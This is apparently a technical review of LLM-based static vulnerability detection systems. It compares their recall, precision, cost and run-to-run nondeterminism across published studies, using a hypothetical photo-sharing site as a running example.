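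In *RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the list grows during the analysis. RepoAudit starts from places that a tool picks out, such as every point where a program sets a pointer to null, so that it points to nothing. The model reads the function containing such a point and traces where the value can go. If the value leaves the function, RepoAudit continues with the functions that receive it. In one real bug, `field2json` could return null, and its caller `parse_msg` used the result without checking it. If the model had overlooked the null return, RepoAudit would not have followed the value into `parse_msg`.

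RepoAudit found 40 real bugs in 15 projects, 21 of them already known, with a precision of 78%. These figures don't measure recall, because they don't include the bugs RepoAudit missed. RepoAudit's validator removes false alarms by checking the model's claims and the conditions along each path.

KNighter's list is part of a program's code. The model uses a past bug fix to write a whole checker for the Clang Static Analyzer, a conventional tool for C and C++. The checker's code determines which functions it recognises and when it reports a bug. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* found that these checkers recognised only a few functions that release memory, such as the Linux kernel's `kfree`. Adding another function often took more than 100 lines of C. KNighter's developers had not measured its recall on known bugs. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability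 Patterns* (2025) also describes KNighter as limited on complex bugs such as use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

Checking that such a program compiles does not reveal a missing entry. *Less Is More* (2026) describes QLCoder, in which a model writes complete CodeQL queries. All of its queries compiled, but only 53.4% succeeded on the IRIS benchmark. These failures can have many causes, but a query that lacks a sink still compiles.

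The listed items can also be beliefs instead of functions. CREED, the system in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, has a model list what a function's developer seems to have believed, then look for ways each belief could be wrong. One sign-in function returned the same error for an unknown user as for a wrong password. The developer presumably believed that this kept attackers from learning who had an account, but the function took longer to respond when the user existed. If the model leaves that belief off its list, it has nothing to check the timing difference against. CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities.

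### A bug has to survive every stage

IRIS reports a flow only if it passes five stages. CodeQL must select both ends as candidates, the model must label the source, the model must label the sink, CodeQL must find the route between them, and the model must keep the flow in its final review. The other systems have different stages, but they also report a bug only if it passes every stage.

If Kᵢ is the set of bugs that stage i would keep, the real bugs in the report are B ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ. The pipeline is therefore sound only if every Kᵢ contains all of B. Recall cannot exceed that of the weakest stage. If stage i would keep a share rᵢ of the real bugs, then

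1 − Σ(1 − rᵢ) ≤ recall ≤ min rᵢ

The lower limit applies when each stage loses different bugs, and the upper limit when all stages lose the same ones. If the losses are independent, recall is the product of the rᵢ. Five stages that each keep 90% of bugs have a combined recall between 50% and 90%, or about 59% if their losses are independent.

A bug can sometimes reach the report by a second route. LLMSA, a system by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMSA*, makes this easy to see because it derives its results from explicit rules such as

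R₁(x, y) ← R₂(x, z), R₃(z, y)

Under this rule, R₁ holds for x and y if some z satisfies both conditions on the right. Some of these facts come from a parser and others from a model. If the model omits R₂(x, z), the analysis can't derive R₁(x, y) unless a different z or another rule supports it. On the photo site, each bug can be derived in only one way, so the analysis misses a bug if any fact in its derivation is missing.

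An experiment with IRIS shows how two lists depend on each other. Li and colleagues combined the source and sink lists of CodeQL and GPT-4 in all four ways:

| Sources from | Sinks from | Vulnerabilities found, of 120 | Path traversal, of 55 | Code injection, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | CodeQL | 27 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | CodeQL | 36 | 28 | 0 |
| CodeQL | GPT-4 | 24 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 55 | 31 | 8 |

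Path traversal lets an attacker use a file name to reach files outside the intended folder, and code injection lets an attacker's text run as code. Using GPT-4's sources alone led to nine more detections and using its sinks alone led to three fewer, but using both led to 28 more. Many of the vulnerabilities had a source and a sink that were both missing from CodeQL's lists, so correcting only one list didn't help detect them.

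The three lost detections show that a new list can also remove useful entries. GPT-4's lists replaced CodeQL's and contained about 87% of CodeQL's sinks. Merging the two would have kept every pair that either one covered, but there would have been more flows to review.

Results also depend on the query that searches for a bug, not just on the lists of sources and sinks. MoCQ, the system in *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns*, has a model write this query. In a test on 132 Java vulnerabilities, MoCQ's queries did better than CodeQL's built-in ones, both with CodeQL's lists and with lists made by IRIS.

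### When a missing entry causes a false alarm

An omission does not always hide a bug. IRIS defines a dangerous flow as a path from a source to a sink with no guard anywhere on it. Under this definition, adding a source, a sink or a possible step between them can only add reports, while adding a guard can only remove them. Leaving out an entry has the opposite effect:

| Missing entry | Likely error | Example on the photo site |
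|---|---|---|
| source | missed bug | without the search text, flows 1 and 2 disappear |
| sink | missed bug | without the outgoing request, flow 6 disappears |
| called function | missed bug | without the function that makes thumbnails, flow 5 disappears |
| guard | false alarm | without `escape_html`, the harmless flow 3 looks dangerous |
| alias | either | depends on what the program does under each name |

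An alias is a second name for the same object in memory. Suppose `photo` and `latest` both refer to a newly uploaded picture. If the site stores the file name under `photo` and builds the thumbnail command from `latest`, an analyser that doesn't connect the two names misses flow 5. But if the site stores a caption under `latest`, escapes it under `photo` and then prints it from `latest`, the same analyser misses the escaping and wrongly reports flow 3. LLMSA had a recall of 86% and a precision of 72% when identifying aliases, so it missed some real aliases and reported some false ones.

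Whether an omission causes a false alarm or a missed bug can also depend on the type of bug. A memory leak occurs when a program reserves memory and never releases it. A missing release function makes correct code appear to leak, so it causes false alarms, as a missing guard does. A use-after-free bug occurs when a program uses memory it has already released, so the same omission hides the bug. A missing call can also cause a false alarm about a leak. Claude Code reported a leak in a Linux function that returned early without releasing its memory, but the function's caller handled the failure and released it.

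Most false alarms have causes other than an overlooked guard. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* classified 5,896 false alarms from conventional and model-based tools running on 24 current projects or parts of projects. In 63%, the tool had treated a harmless place in the code as relevant to a vulnerability. IRIS, for example, labelled Java's `Map.put()`, which stores a value in a table, as a sink. Another 15% came from failing to follow the data through other functions or files. Only 9% came from overlooking a guard or a similar protective step, though the share was 21% for IRIS with GPT-5.4. Codex did most of the classifying, and it was right in 88% of the 425 cases checked by hand.

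### What happened on 265 known vulnerabilities

The same study ran the four systems, two general coding agents and several conventional analysers on 265 known vulnerabilities in real projects. Codex used GPT-5.4 and Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which newer models have since replaced. These were the results for the 110 vulnerabilities in C and C++, where a null-pointer bug means that the program tries to use a pointer that points to nothing:

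| Tool | Memory leaks, of 50 | Use-after-free, of 25 | Null-pointer bugs, of 35 | Total, of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34 | 10 | 22 | 66 |
| Claude Code | 40 | 9 | 16 | 65 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| KNighter with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two agents had an average recall of 59.55% and a precision of 32.19%. The true precision may be higher, because the scoring counted reports that matched no known vulnerability as false alarms, and some of these could describe undiscovered bugs. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

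RepoAudit and Codex used the same model here, so the difference between RepoAudit's 2 detections and Codex's 66 must come from the software around it. By default, RepoAudit recognises only a limited set of common functions that reserve or release memory. Codex can search the project for other such functions and change its plan as it reads.

Even so, the agents mostly failed for the same two reasons as the specialised systems. Either they did not recognise that a function was relevant, or they did but never examined the place where the vulnerable code called it. These two reasons explained 40 of Codex's 44 misses, 40 of Claude Code's 45, all 108 of RepoAudit's and 97 of KNighter's 110. In KNighter's other 13 misses, its checkers recognised the function, but their conditions did not cover the way it was used.

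One of the leaks involved `nlmsg_new`, a project-specific function that reserves memory for a message. The faulty code returned early without releasing that memory. Both agents searched the file for functions that might reserve memory, but neither identified `nlmsg_new` among more than 17,000 lines, so they had no reason to check whether the program released its memory.

Other misses came from faulty reasoning about code that the agent had found. In the image-processing software ImageMagick, Claude Code examined the memory block `compressed_pixels` and judged it safe because the function released it near the end. But on the faulty path, the function returned before releasing it. A complete list of memory functions would not have corrected that judgement.

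To measure how much the lists mattered, the researchers gave four tools a perfect list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, then repeated the test on the 50 leaks:

| Tool | Found by default | Found with perfect lists | Default result as a share of the perfect-list result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 (80%) | 48 (96%) | 83% |
| Codex | 34 (68%) | 45 (90%) | 76% |
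| CodeQL | 3 (6%) | 28 (56%) | 11% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 (48%) | 0% |

By the stage-by-stage rule, a tool's recall with perfect lists shows the share of leaks its other stages can handle. The last column estimates the share of those leaks that the tool still finds with its usual knowledge of memory functions. This estimate assumes that the tool, when given perfect lists, still found every leak it had found by default. For CodeQL, knowledge of memory functions was by far the weaker stage. For Claude Code, the two stages were closer, at 83% and 96%.

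Perfect lists may help an agent both recognise a function and decide to inspect its uses. The experiment shows that good lists are valuable but cannot separate these two effects. Even with these lists, RepoAudit missed 26 leaks, mainly because the model described routes through the code incompletely or in a form that the next stage could not read. CodeQL missed 22, often because its queries are written on the assumption that once a program stores memory in a longer-lived object, some other code will release it.

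### The Java results

The study's 155 Java vulnerabilities included path traversal, several kinds of injection, and resource leaks, such as files that a program opens and never closes. Not every tool handles every type, so the totals differ:

| Tool | Vulnerabilities found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 127 of 155 | 82% | 33% |
| Codex | 99 of 155 | 64% | 52% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 of 105 | 41% | 5% |
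| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 of 105 | 31% | 7% |
| CodeQL | 22 of 155 | 14% | 10% |
| LLMDFA with GPT-5.4 | 1 of 39 | 3% | 20% |

LLMDFA's recall is far below the figure in its original paper. The researchers traced 38 misses to sources and sinks that did not match the functions the projects used. The model's choices tended to resemble the examples in its prompt. IRIS avoids much of this problem because CodeQL first collects the functions that occur in the project, and the model only labels them.

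IRIS had lower recall with the newer GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, finding ten fewer vulnerabilities, but it also produced 443 warnings instead of 801. Both numbers would fall if GPT-5.4 labelled fewer functions or dismissed more flows in the final review. Each configuration was run only once, so part of the difference may also be due to chance.

INFERROI shows that a fixed pipeline can do well on the narrow task of finding resource leaks. Its model identifies the statements that open, close or check a resource, and a conventional algorithm then looks for paths on which the program never closes a resource it opened. With GPT-5.4, INFERROI found 33 of 50 leaks, compared with 39 for Codex and 45 for Claude Code.

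### Call graphs written by models

To follow data between functions, an analyser needs to know which functions call which. A call graph records this, with a node for each function and an edge for each possible call. It is sound if it includes every call that can happen, and complete if it includes only calls that can happen. If an edge is missing, the analyser can miss every data flow that passes through that call.

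In *LLMs for Call Graph Construction*, Sunil (2024) had 26 models write call graphs for small test programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, and compared the results with those of conventional tools. The models included early versions of GPT, Llama and Mistral, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In Python, the conventional tool PyCG did much better than the models. In JavaScript, the conventional tool Jelly scored higher than the models on soundness, and several models did poorly.

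In Java, several models produced graphs with high soundness scores. But they had an advantage over the conventional tool SootUp, which supports few of the features that the test programs used to choose which function to call while running. The JavaScript tool TAJS did badly because it did not support newer parts of the language. The comparisons therefore depended heavily on which features each tool supported. Small test programs also leave out the difficulty of finding every relevant call in a large project.

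Conventional call graphs can be far from sound too. Sunil cites a precision of 99.2% for PyCG but a recall of only about 70%. If edges were missing independently, a flow through three calls would remain connected only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), even with a perfect list of sources and sinks.

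## Having a program make the list and the model judge each item

Language models are better at judging single items than at listing them all, so one way to prevent omissions is to have a conventional program list every candidate, such as every function call in the code, and have the model answer one narrow question about each.

Suppose the photo site's code contains 300 function calls. A parser, which breaks code down into its grammatical parts, finds all of them, including the outgoing request. The software around the model then prompts it once for each call to judge whether the call would be dangerous if an attacker controlled its input. For each of the six sinks, the model also judges whether untrusted data can reach it without passing a guard that suits that operation. The model therefore has to judge `clean_name` separately for saving to disk and for the thumbnail command. It may still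 get flow 5 wrong, but unlike an omission, a wrong answer leaves a record that someone can check.

This analysis is sound only if the listing program includes every real bug and the model rejects none of them. The listing program can at best guarantee the first condition.

A long list also gives the model more chances to raise false alarms. If it wrongly labels 2% of the 294 harmless calls as dangerous, it adds about six false sinks to the six real ones.

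### BugStone-E2E, step by step

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes BugStone-E2E, an IBM system that applies this design to whole projects. Its candidates come from rules based on past bug fixes.

To make its rules, BugStone-E2E started with 19,325 public records of serious vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2026. It linked 5,902 of them to open-source projects and confirmed 2,710 code changes that had fixed a flaw. From each usable fix, it identified which operation had been dangerous and under what condition. Merging overlapping rules left 1,033.

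One rule draws on 13 vulnerabilities in Python projects where outside data reached a shell command without adequate quoting, much like flow 5 on the photo site. The rule lists the calls to look for, such as `os.system`, and what the model should check at each one. A validation step ensures that these calls are the operations that were dangerous before the fix. A rule that instead listed the guard added by the fix would find repaired code and miss vulnerable code.

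A scan then goes through three main steps:

1. **Listing.** The parser Tree-sitter reads the source files without compiling them, and BugStone-E2E lists every call that matches a rule. This step uses no language model, so the same code always gives the same list.
2. **Filtering.** Simple fixed checks remove calls that look harmless, because common functions such as those that copy memory can appear thousands of times. Across 15 scanned targets, this cut about 745,000 candidates to 293,000. BugStone-E2E also merges candidates when related rules point to the same place.
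3. **Judging.** The model receives the remaining candidates in small batches, each from one rule and one source file. It can read nearby code, callers and guards before it labels a candidate as buggy, a false positive or unknown, and it has to give evidence.

The filters partly depend on a model, which judges a sample of candidates before an agent turns recurring harmless patterns into fixed checks. In a test on 979 judged candidates, the new filters removed 261 of the 814 the model had called false positives and none of the other 165. However, BugStone-E2E accepts a filter only if it keeps every candidate the model called buggy or unknown, so keeping all 165 doesn't show how many real bugs the filters remove elsewhere.

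Later stages try to trigger each finding in a running program and, in a prototype, write a fix. Across 14 projects, the model reported 2,933 findings, and BugStone-E2E has taken 2,125 of them to the next stage. Of those, it rejected 1,099 as not a bug or not exploitable and obtained runtime evidence, such as a crash, for 644. So even when the model had a narrow question and the relevant code, the bugs it reported were often not real or not important.

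### What a scan costs

Wu and colleagues measured the workload on an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. The rules matched 30,594 calls. Filtering reduced these to 9,010, and merging duplicates reduced them further to 8,115, which went to the model in 1,345 batches of about six.

Ten repeated scans with the small model gpt-5-mini averaged about 723 million tokens and $161 each, or about 89,000 tokens and two cents per candidate. Even a bounded question can require a lot of reading, because the model may have to follow data through several functions. The cost is low partly because the provider charges much less for text it has already processed. At two cents each, judging all 30,594 matches would have cost about $600.

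Other models judged the same 8,115 candidates once each:

| Model | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini (average of ten scans) | 134 | $161 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 125 | $71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 127 | $900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | $575 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | $330 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that narrow questions do not need the strongest model. The table supports this only in part. Nobody confirmed these findings by running the code, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have missed many bugs or avoided many false alarms. But gpt-5-mini does appear able to replace GPT-5.5 here, since a single scan with the small model covered 78% of the places that GPT-5.5 reported.

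### EVE: loops over lists that a model wrote

Chen and Fleming use a program for a different part of the job. Their method, EVE, starts with the merged component lists from their patent experiment, which had 92% recall. The model answers up to four yes-or-no questions about each entry, and EVE keeps the entry if at least half the answers are yes. A program then goes through the remaining entries in a fixed order.

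Merging the lists cut precision from 57% to 17%. With four validation questions, precision rose to 74% and recall was 81%. The paper presents this recall as an improvement over the 66% from a single prompt, but the voting must also have discarded some real components in the merged list.

EVE's last step was part of a safety analysis that considers every combination of sensor, controller, actuator and type of unsafe action. Models that had to write out the dangerous combinations freely produced about four per document, while a set of nested loops produced 111. These are cases to examine, not confirmed hazards, but the difference shows that a model may write down only a small part of a large set unaided.

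The loops cover every combination of the listed components, but they cannot add a component that the model left out. If the lists of sensors, controllers and actuators each have a recall of 81%, the loops cover about 53% (0.81³) of the real combinations. Chen and Fleming tested EVE on patents, so its figures may not apply to code.

### LLMSA: one question for each pair

LLMSA, the system that combines facts from a parser and a model through explicit rules, can reduce a listing task to yes-or-no questions. Suppose a rule needs to know which values in a program affect which others. Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways to ask:

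- list all pairs in which one value affects another;
- given one value, list all the values at the other end;
- given two values, say whether the first affects the second.

LLMSA queries the model only after the parser and the other parts of the rule have supplied as many values as possible, which keeps each question as narrow as possible. For the photo site's four sources and six sinks, it would use 24 yes-or-no questions about flows. It also stores the answers to avoid repeating questions.

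Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the wording on small Java programs, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives recall:

| Task | List all pairs | Given the end, list the starts | Given the start, list the ends | LLMSA's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases | 0% | 34% | 59% | 86% |
| Path traversal | 0% | 16% | 54% | 90% |
| Cross-site scripting (as in flow 2) | 0% | 20% | 49% | 94% |
| Division by zero | 0% | 25% | 77% | 71% |
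| Code that affects a given value | 16% | 85% | not applicable | 85% |

Narrower questions usually helped a great deal. Recall on division by zero was an exception, although LLMSA's precision there was 55%, compared with 40% when the model listed the ends. The scores of zero are so extreme that they may have another cause besides ordinary omission, such as listed expressions that didn't match the ones the parser found.

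GPT-4, a stronger model, needed less help on these short programs. Without LLMSA's rules, it found all 100 path traversal bugs and 97 of 100 cross-site scripting bugs. LLMSA with GPT-3.5 Turbo found 90 and 94, but with higher precision. On 70 vulnerabilities in real Android malware, LLMSA's recall was 79%, compared with 56% for GPT-4 and 70% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. All these models are now old.

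The person who writes LLMSA's rules decides how much listing is left to the model. If a rule first has the parser collect the result of every function call, LLMSA can have the model judge whether each result is a source. One of the paper's simplified example rules supplies no such values, so the model would have to list the sources itself.

### Asking for a query instead of a list

A model can also write the test that selects items, and a program can then apply it to every item. This worked almost perfectly for word lists when the prompt stated the rule, but for security bugs the model has to discover the rule first.

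In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had an agent write a CodeQL query from the description of a known vulnerability and its fix. QLCoder accepts a query only if it runs, reports a flow through the repaired lines in the vulnerable version, and reports no such flow in the fixed version. The agent gets up to ten attempts. About half of its queries passed this test. Each query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average.

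Once the query exists, CodeQL applies it to all the code it can analyse. But the test covers only one bug, so a query could pass by describing that bug very narrowly. On 130 vulnerabilities, QLCoder's queries had a recall of 80%, compared with 35% for IRIS and 20% for CodeQL's own queries. The comparison favours QLCoder, because it was given each vulnerability and its fix beforehand. One of its queries also led to two previously unknown bugs in other projects, which is better evidence that a query can generalise.

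Models can also extend the set of known patterns. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* reports that the system MoCQ found 46 patterns that experts had missed. In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) repeatedly refine such detectors on sets of known vulnerabilities. Their system detected 64 of 66 vulnerabilities in two benchmarks.

### Asking about every operation

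*Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) describes PySEType, a tool that works without a list of sinks. It follows a Python program from the points where outside requests enter. At each operation that can change what a value means, it sends the model a question of roughly 200 tokens. The model describes the value in words, such as "file path from user", and PySEType checks whether the next operation can safely accept that value.

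In one real vulnerability, a file path from a web request was passed to the library function `to_markdown`, which opens the file at that path. CodeQL and the Python analyser Bandit both missed the bug because neither listed the function as one that reads a file. PySEType does not need such an entry because the model can work out from the code what the function does. On the photo site, the model could flag the outgoing request even if nobody had listed it as a sink.

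PySEType's largest scan covered 195 entry points, took about 14 hours and cost an estimated $3.19. Wang, Xu and Asokan argue that the fixed traversal guarantees coverage, but this applies only to code that PySEType can reach from the entry points it recognises.

The designs therefore leave different decisions to the model:

| System | What a program covers exhaustively | What still depends on a model |
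|---|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E | calls that match a rule, in files the parser can read | the rules, some of the filters and each verdict |
| EVE | combinations of the listed components | the lists of components and the votes on each entry |
| LLMSA | combinations of the values supplied to a question | the answers, and any list the parser does not supply |
| QLCoder | flows that match the query and that CodeQL can trace | the query's sources, sinks and guards |
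| PySEType | operations it can reach from recognised entry points | the meaning of each value and whether its use is safe |

### Where items still go missing

Suppose BugStone-E2E scans the photo site with rules for database queries, web pages, saved files and shell commands, but none for outgoing requests, so flow 6 never becomes a candidate. If the results page is a template in a format the parser cannot read, flow 2 is left out too. A filter that removes any call whose input passed through `clean_name` then removes the harmless flow 4 along with flow 5. The model receives only flows 1 and 3. Even if it judges both correctly, recall is 25%.

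Missing rules were a major cause of omissions in the Pillow experiment. The old version contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, and 14 of them never appeared on the list of candidates. BugStone-E2E had no rule for the type of flaw in eight of those 14. The filter removed two of the other seven, which left five for the model to judge, so better judgement could not have raised recall on these flaws above 24%.

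Rules written by people have the same weakness. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) cites a test in which six analysers for C missed between 47% and 80% of 192 known vulnerabilities.

A parser can also fail to read part of a project. Wu and colleagues compared BugStone-E2E with three other systems on 64 known flaws in the encryption library wolfSSL. All the systems missed 21 of them, including four in hand-written assembly code and a header file that none of the systems parsed.

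A rule that checks each call separately cannot find flaws that appear only across successive calls. One such flaw, in wolfSSL, involved a nonce, a number that an encryption method must not use twice with the same key. Each encryption call can look correct on its own, and none of the systems reported the flaw.

Missing checks are a related problem because they often leave no pattern for a rule to match, as *SPLASH* (2026) points out. Suppose the photo site let any member delete anyone's photos. A list of all function calls would include the deletion, and the model could look for an ownership check. A rule that looks only for untrusted text in dangerous places would not select the deletion. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* found that rules struggled with such ownership checks in real software.

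Filters can remove bugs even if they passed a safety check when they were built. BugStone-E2E's filters kept all 165 protected candidates in the test used to build them, but on Pillow they removed two of the seven listed vulnerabilities. Seven is too few to estimate a reliable rate.

Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, filter much more heavily. OpenAnt extracts every function from a project and keeps only those it can reach from entry points, the places where outside data enters. In the encryption library OpenSSL, this reduced 15,232 functions to 390, and a model then selected 49 for close inspection. Korda and Evron say that the first filter preserves the code an attacker could reach. That depends on OpenAnt recognising every entry point, and it looks for them using signs such as web route markers and typical parameter names. Korda and Evron did not measure recall on collections of known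 vulnerabilities, arguing that many of them fall outside what OpenAnt is meant to find.

A query can also fail to finish. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, 21 of CodeQL's 104 security queries each failed to finish within four hours on a repository of 16,433 files. The unfinished queries included those for command injection and forged outgoing requests, the kinds of bug in flows 5 and 6.

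## Why the same analysis reports different bugs on the same code

A conventional analyser normally gives the same report every time it runs on the same code with the same rules, but a language model may not. On the photo site, a model could report flow 5 in one scan, because `clean_name` lets semicolons into the thumbnail command, and dismiss it in the next. A single scan therefore gives only one of the reports the analysis could have produced, and a bug missing from it might appear in a second scan.

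### Where the variation enters

The most direct source of variation is sampling, the random choice of each token. The model gives every possible next token a score z, and software called a decoder turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance matters. Suppose the model is about to write its verdict on flow 5 and only two tokens are plausible, "dangerous" with a score of 1.4 and "safe" with a score of 1.0. The decoder picks "dangerous" 60% of the time at T = 1 and 69% of the time at T = 0.5. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so decoders take the token with the highest score at that setting, and the verdict is always "dangerous". Sampling can also be repeatable at higher temperatures. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a computer's random draws come from a fixed procedure,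 so the same starting number, or seed, gives the same tokens as long as the model computes exactly the same scores.

Even identical prompts can get different scores, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of the steps can matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that calls this changing load the main reason models' answers vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. When the arithmetic did not depend on the load, all 1,000 answers were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang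 and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same remedy for SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

Load is one of several such factors. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of processors and the precision of the arithmetic also change the answers of reasoning models at temperature zero. These rounding differences are tiny, so at temperature zero they change a token only if the two best candidates are almost tied. But a near-tie is more likely somewhere in a long answer, and once one token changes, everything after it can change too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities and found that those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. Rounding therefore mainly affects borderline judgements, such as the one on flow 5.

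Small differences between an agent's runs can grow, because its early choices determine what it reads later. One run on the photo site might open the upload code first and find flow 5, while another starts with the search page and stops before it reaches the uploads. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, shows that if a run involves L sampled decisions, each with a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice, then two runs follow the same path with a probability of at most κᴸ. With κ = 0.99 and 200 decisions, that is 13%. Different paths can still lead to the same findings, but two customers of the system in the paper got different numbers of findings from repeated scans of unchanged code. The paper recommends choosing files by fixed rules and limiting how long the agent can explore.

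The grouping of candidates also affects the verdicts. When one prompt contains several candidates, the model's verdict on the first becomes part of the input for the second. Moving a candidate to a different group therefore changes the input for its verdict, even if the code and the question stay the same.

Finally, a provider can change a model or the software that runs it without changing the model's name. Some providers let users set a seed but, as Hydari and Iqbal note, promise only a best effort at repeatability because of such changes.

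A fixed temperature above zero removes none of these sources. Temperature zero removes only the first:

| Source of variation | Does temperature zero remove it? | What else can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| random choice of tokens | yes | a fixed seed |
| rounding that depends on server load | no | arithmetic that gives the same result at any load |
| order in which an agent opens files | only the part that comes from sampling | a fixed list of files to read |
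| grouping of candidates in a prompt | no | the same groups every time, or one candidate per prompt |
| changes to the model or its server | no | a fixed model version on the user's own machines |

### Ten scans of Pillow

Wu and colleagues measured how much bug reports vary when the model gets the same input each time. They scanned the old version of the image library Pillow ten times with BugStone-E2E, in which a program lists the candidates and a model, here gpt-5-mini, judges them. Every scan gave the model the same 8,115 candidates in the same 1,345 batches, so any difference between the reports had to come from its verdicts.

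| Scan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 138 | 143 | 131 | 131 | 133 | 135 | 132 | 147 | 128 | 125 |
| Findings in no other scan | 8 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The number of findings per scan was fairly steady, between 125 and 147, but the reported places changed from scan to scan. The ten scans reported 243 distinct places. Only 56 appeared in every scan, and 55 appeared in just one. An average scan reported 55% of the 243 places.

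The model still gave 93.1% of the candidates the same verdict in all ten scans, but for most candidates that verdict was a rejection. Consistently rejecting thousands of harmless-looking calls raises the overall agreement rate without affecting the report. An agreement rate over all candidates can therefore make an analysis look far more repeatable than its findings are.

The verdict switched between "buggy" and "false positive" for 509 candidates (6.3%). In total, there were 1,087 cases where a scan left out a place that another scan had reported. In 1,061 of these (97.6%), the model had examined the place and changed its verdict to "false positive". In the other 26, it gave no firm verdict. None of the omissions came from a technical failure.

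Some findings rested on more than one "buggy" verdict within a single scan. Of these, 73% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 16% of findings that rested on a single verdict. A user can therefore get some idea of how stable a finding is by counting its verdicts, without running another scan.

The 509 candidates whose verdicts changed were also concentrated in only 153 batches, whereas a random spread would have reached about 435. Within a batch, the correlation between changes was 0.71, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the verdicts always change together. Between batches it was practically zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that a batch behaves partly like one decision. Part of the clustering may have a simpler cause, since each batch contains calls from one file that match one rule, and if one of these similar calls is borderline, the others are likely to be too.

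When a model's verdicts on the bugs in a batch are correlated, it is more likely to miss many of them in the same scan. Suppose a batch contains six real bugs and the model has a 20% chance of dismissing each. It misses an average of 1.2 bugs per scan whether or not the verdicts are correlated. But it misses all six in about one scan in 16,000 if the verdicts are independent, and in one scan in five if it always dismisses either all of the bugs or none.

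Repeating the scan brought in more places, but each repetition added fewer:

| Number of scans combined | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of distinct places | 134 | 166 | 184 | 208 | 243 |
| Share of the ten-scan total | 55.3% | 68% | 75.8% | 85.7% | 100% |

Even ten scans probably missed some places this set-up would report, since the total estimated from the overlaps between scans is about 302. Changing the model made little more difference than repeating the scan. The ten scans with gpt-5-mini covered 97% to 99% of the places reported by each of three other GPT models, which suggests that these models flag the same candidates.

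Nobody confirmed the findings by running the code, so some of the added places are probably false alarms. The vulnerabilities that became public later allow a small check on recall. Of the five that reached the model, a typical scan reported one, and all ten scans together reported four. Repeating the scan could not recover the other 16 vulnerabilities, because earlier steps had dropped them before they reached the model.

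### Other measurements of repeatability

The Pillow scans fixed the list of candidates in advance. Ten runs of OpenAI's Codex security scanner on the same code overlapped less than those of BugStone-E2E, as one would expect from an agent with more freedom, though the two systems report findings at different stages of their work. *AgentLens* (2026) gave a model the same map of a program's possible attack paths five times and confirmed seven or eight vulnerabilities each time. This suggests that a fixed starting point keeps the number of vulnerabilities stable, but the Pillow scans show that the bugs reported can change even when their number stays steady.

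Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, found the same pattern in WordPress plugins. They tested six models on four plugins, each with one known vulnerability, using five prompts. They ran each of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt three times per model, and counted a model as consistent on a combination if it found the vulnerability all three times or missed it all three times. Consistency ranged from 50% for the two Qwen models to 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability in exactly 7 of the 20 combinations in every round, but they were not the same 7 each time. On 10 of the 20, it found the vulnerability in some rounds and missed it in others.

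The most consistent model was not the best at finding bugs. The published rates imply that Gemini found the vulnerability every time in nine combinations, missed it every time in ten and had mixed results in one. Claude Opus 4.6 found it every time in ten, missed it every time in five and had mixed results in five. If a user had pooled the three runs, Claude would have found the vulnerability in 15 combinations and Gemini in 10. Some of Claude's inconsistency therefore came from finding the vulnerability sometimes rather than never.

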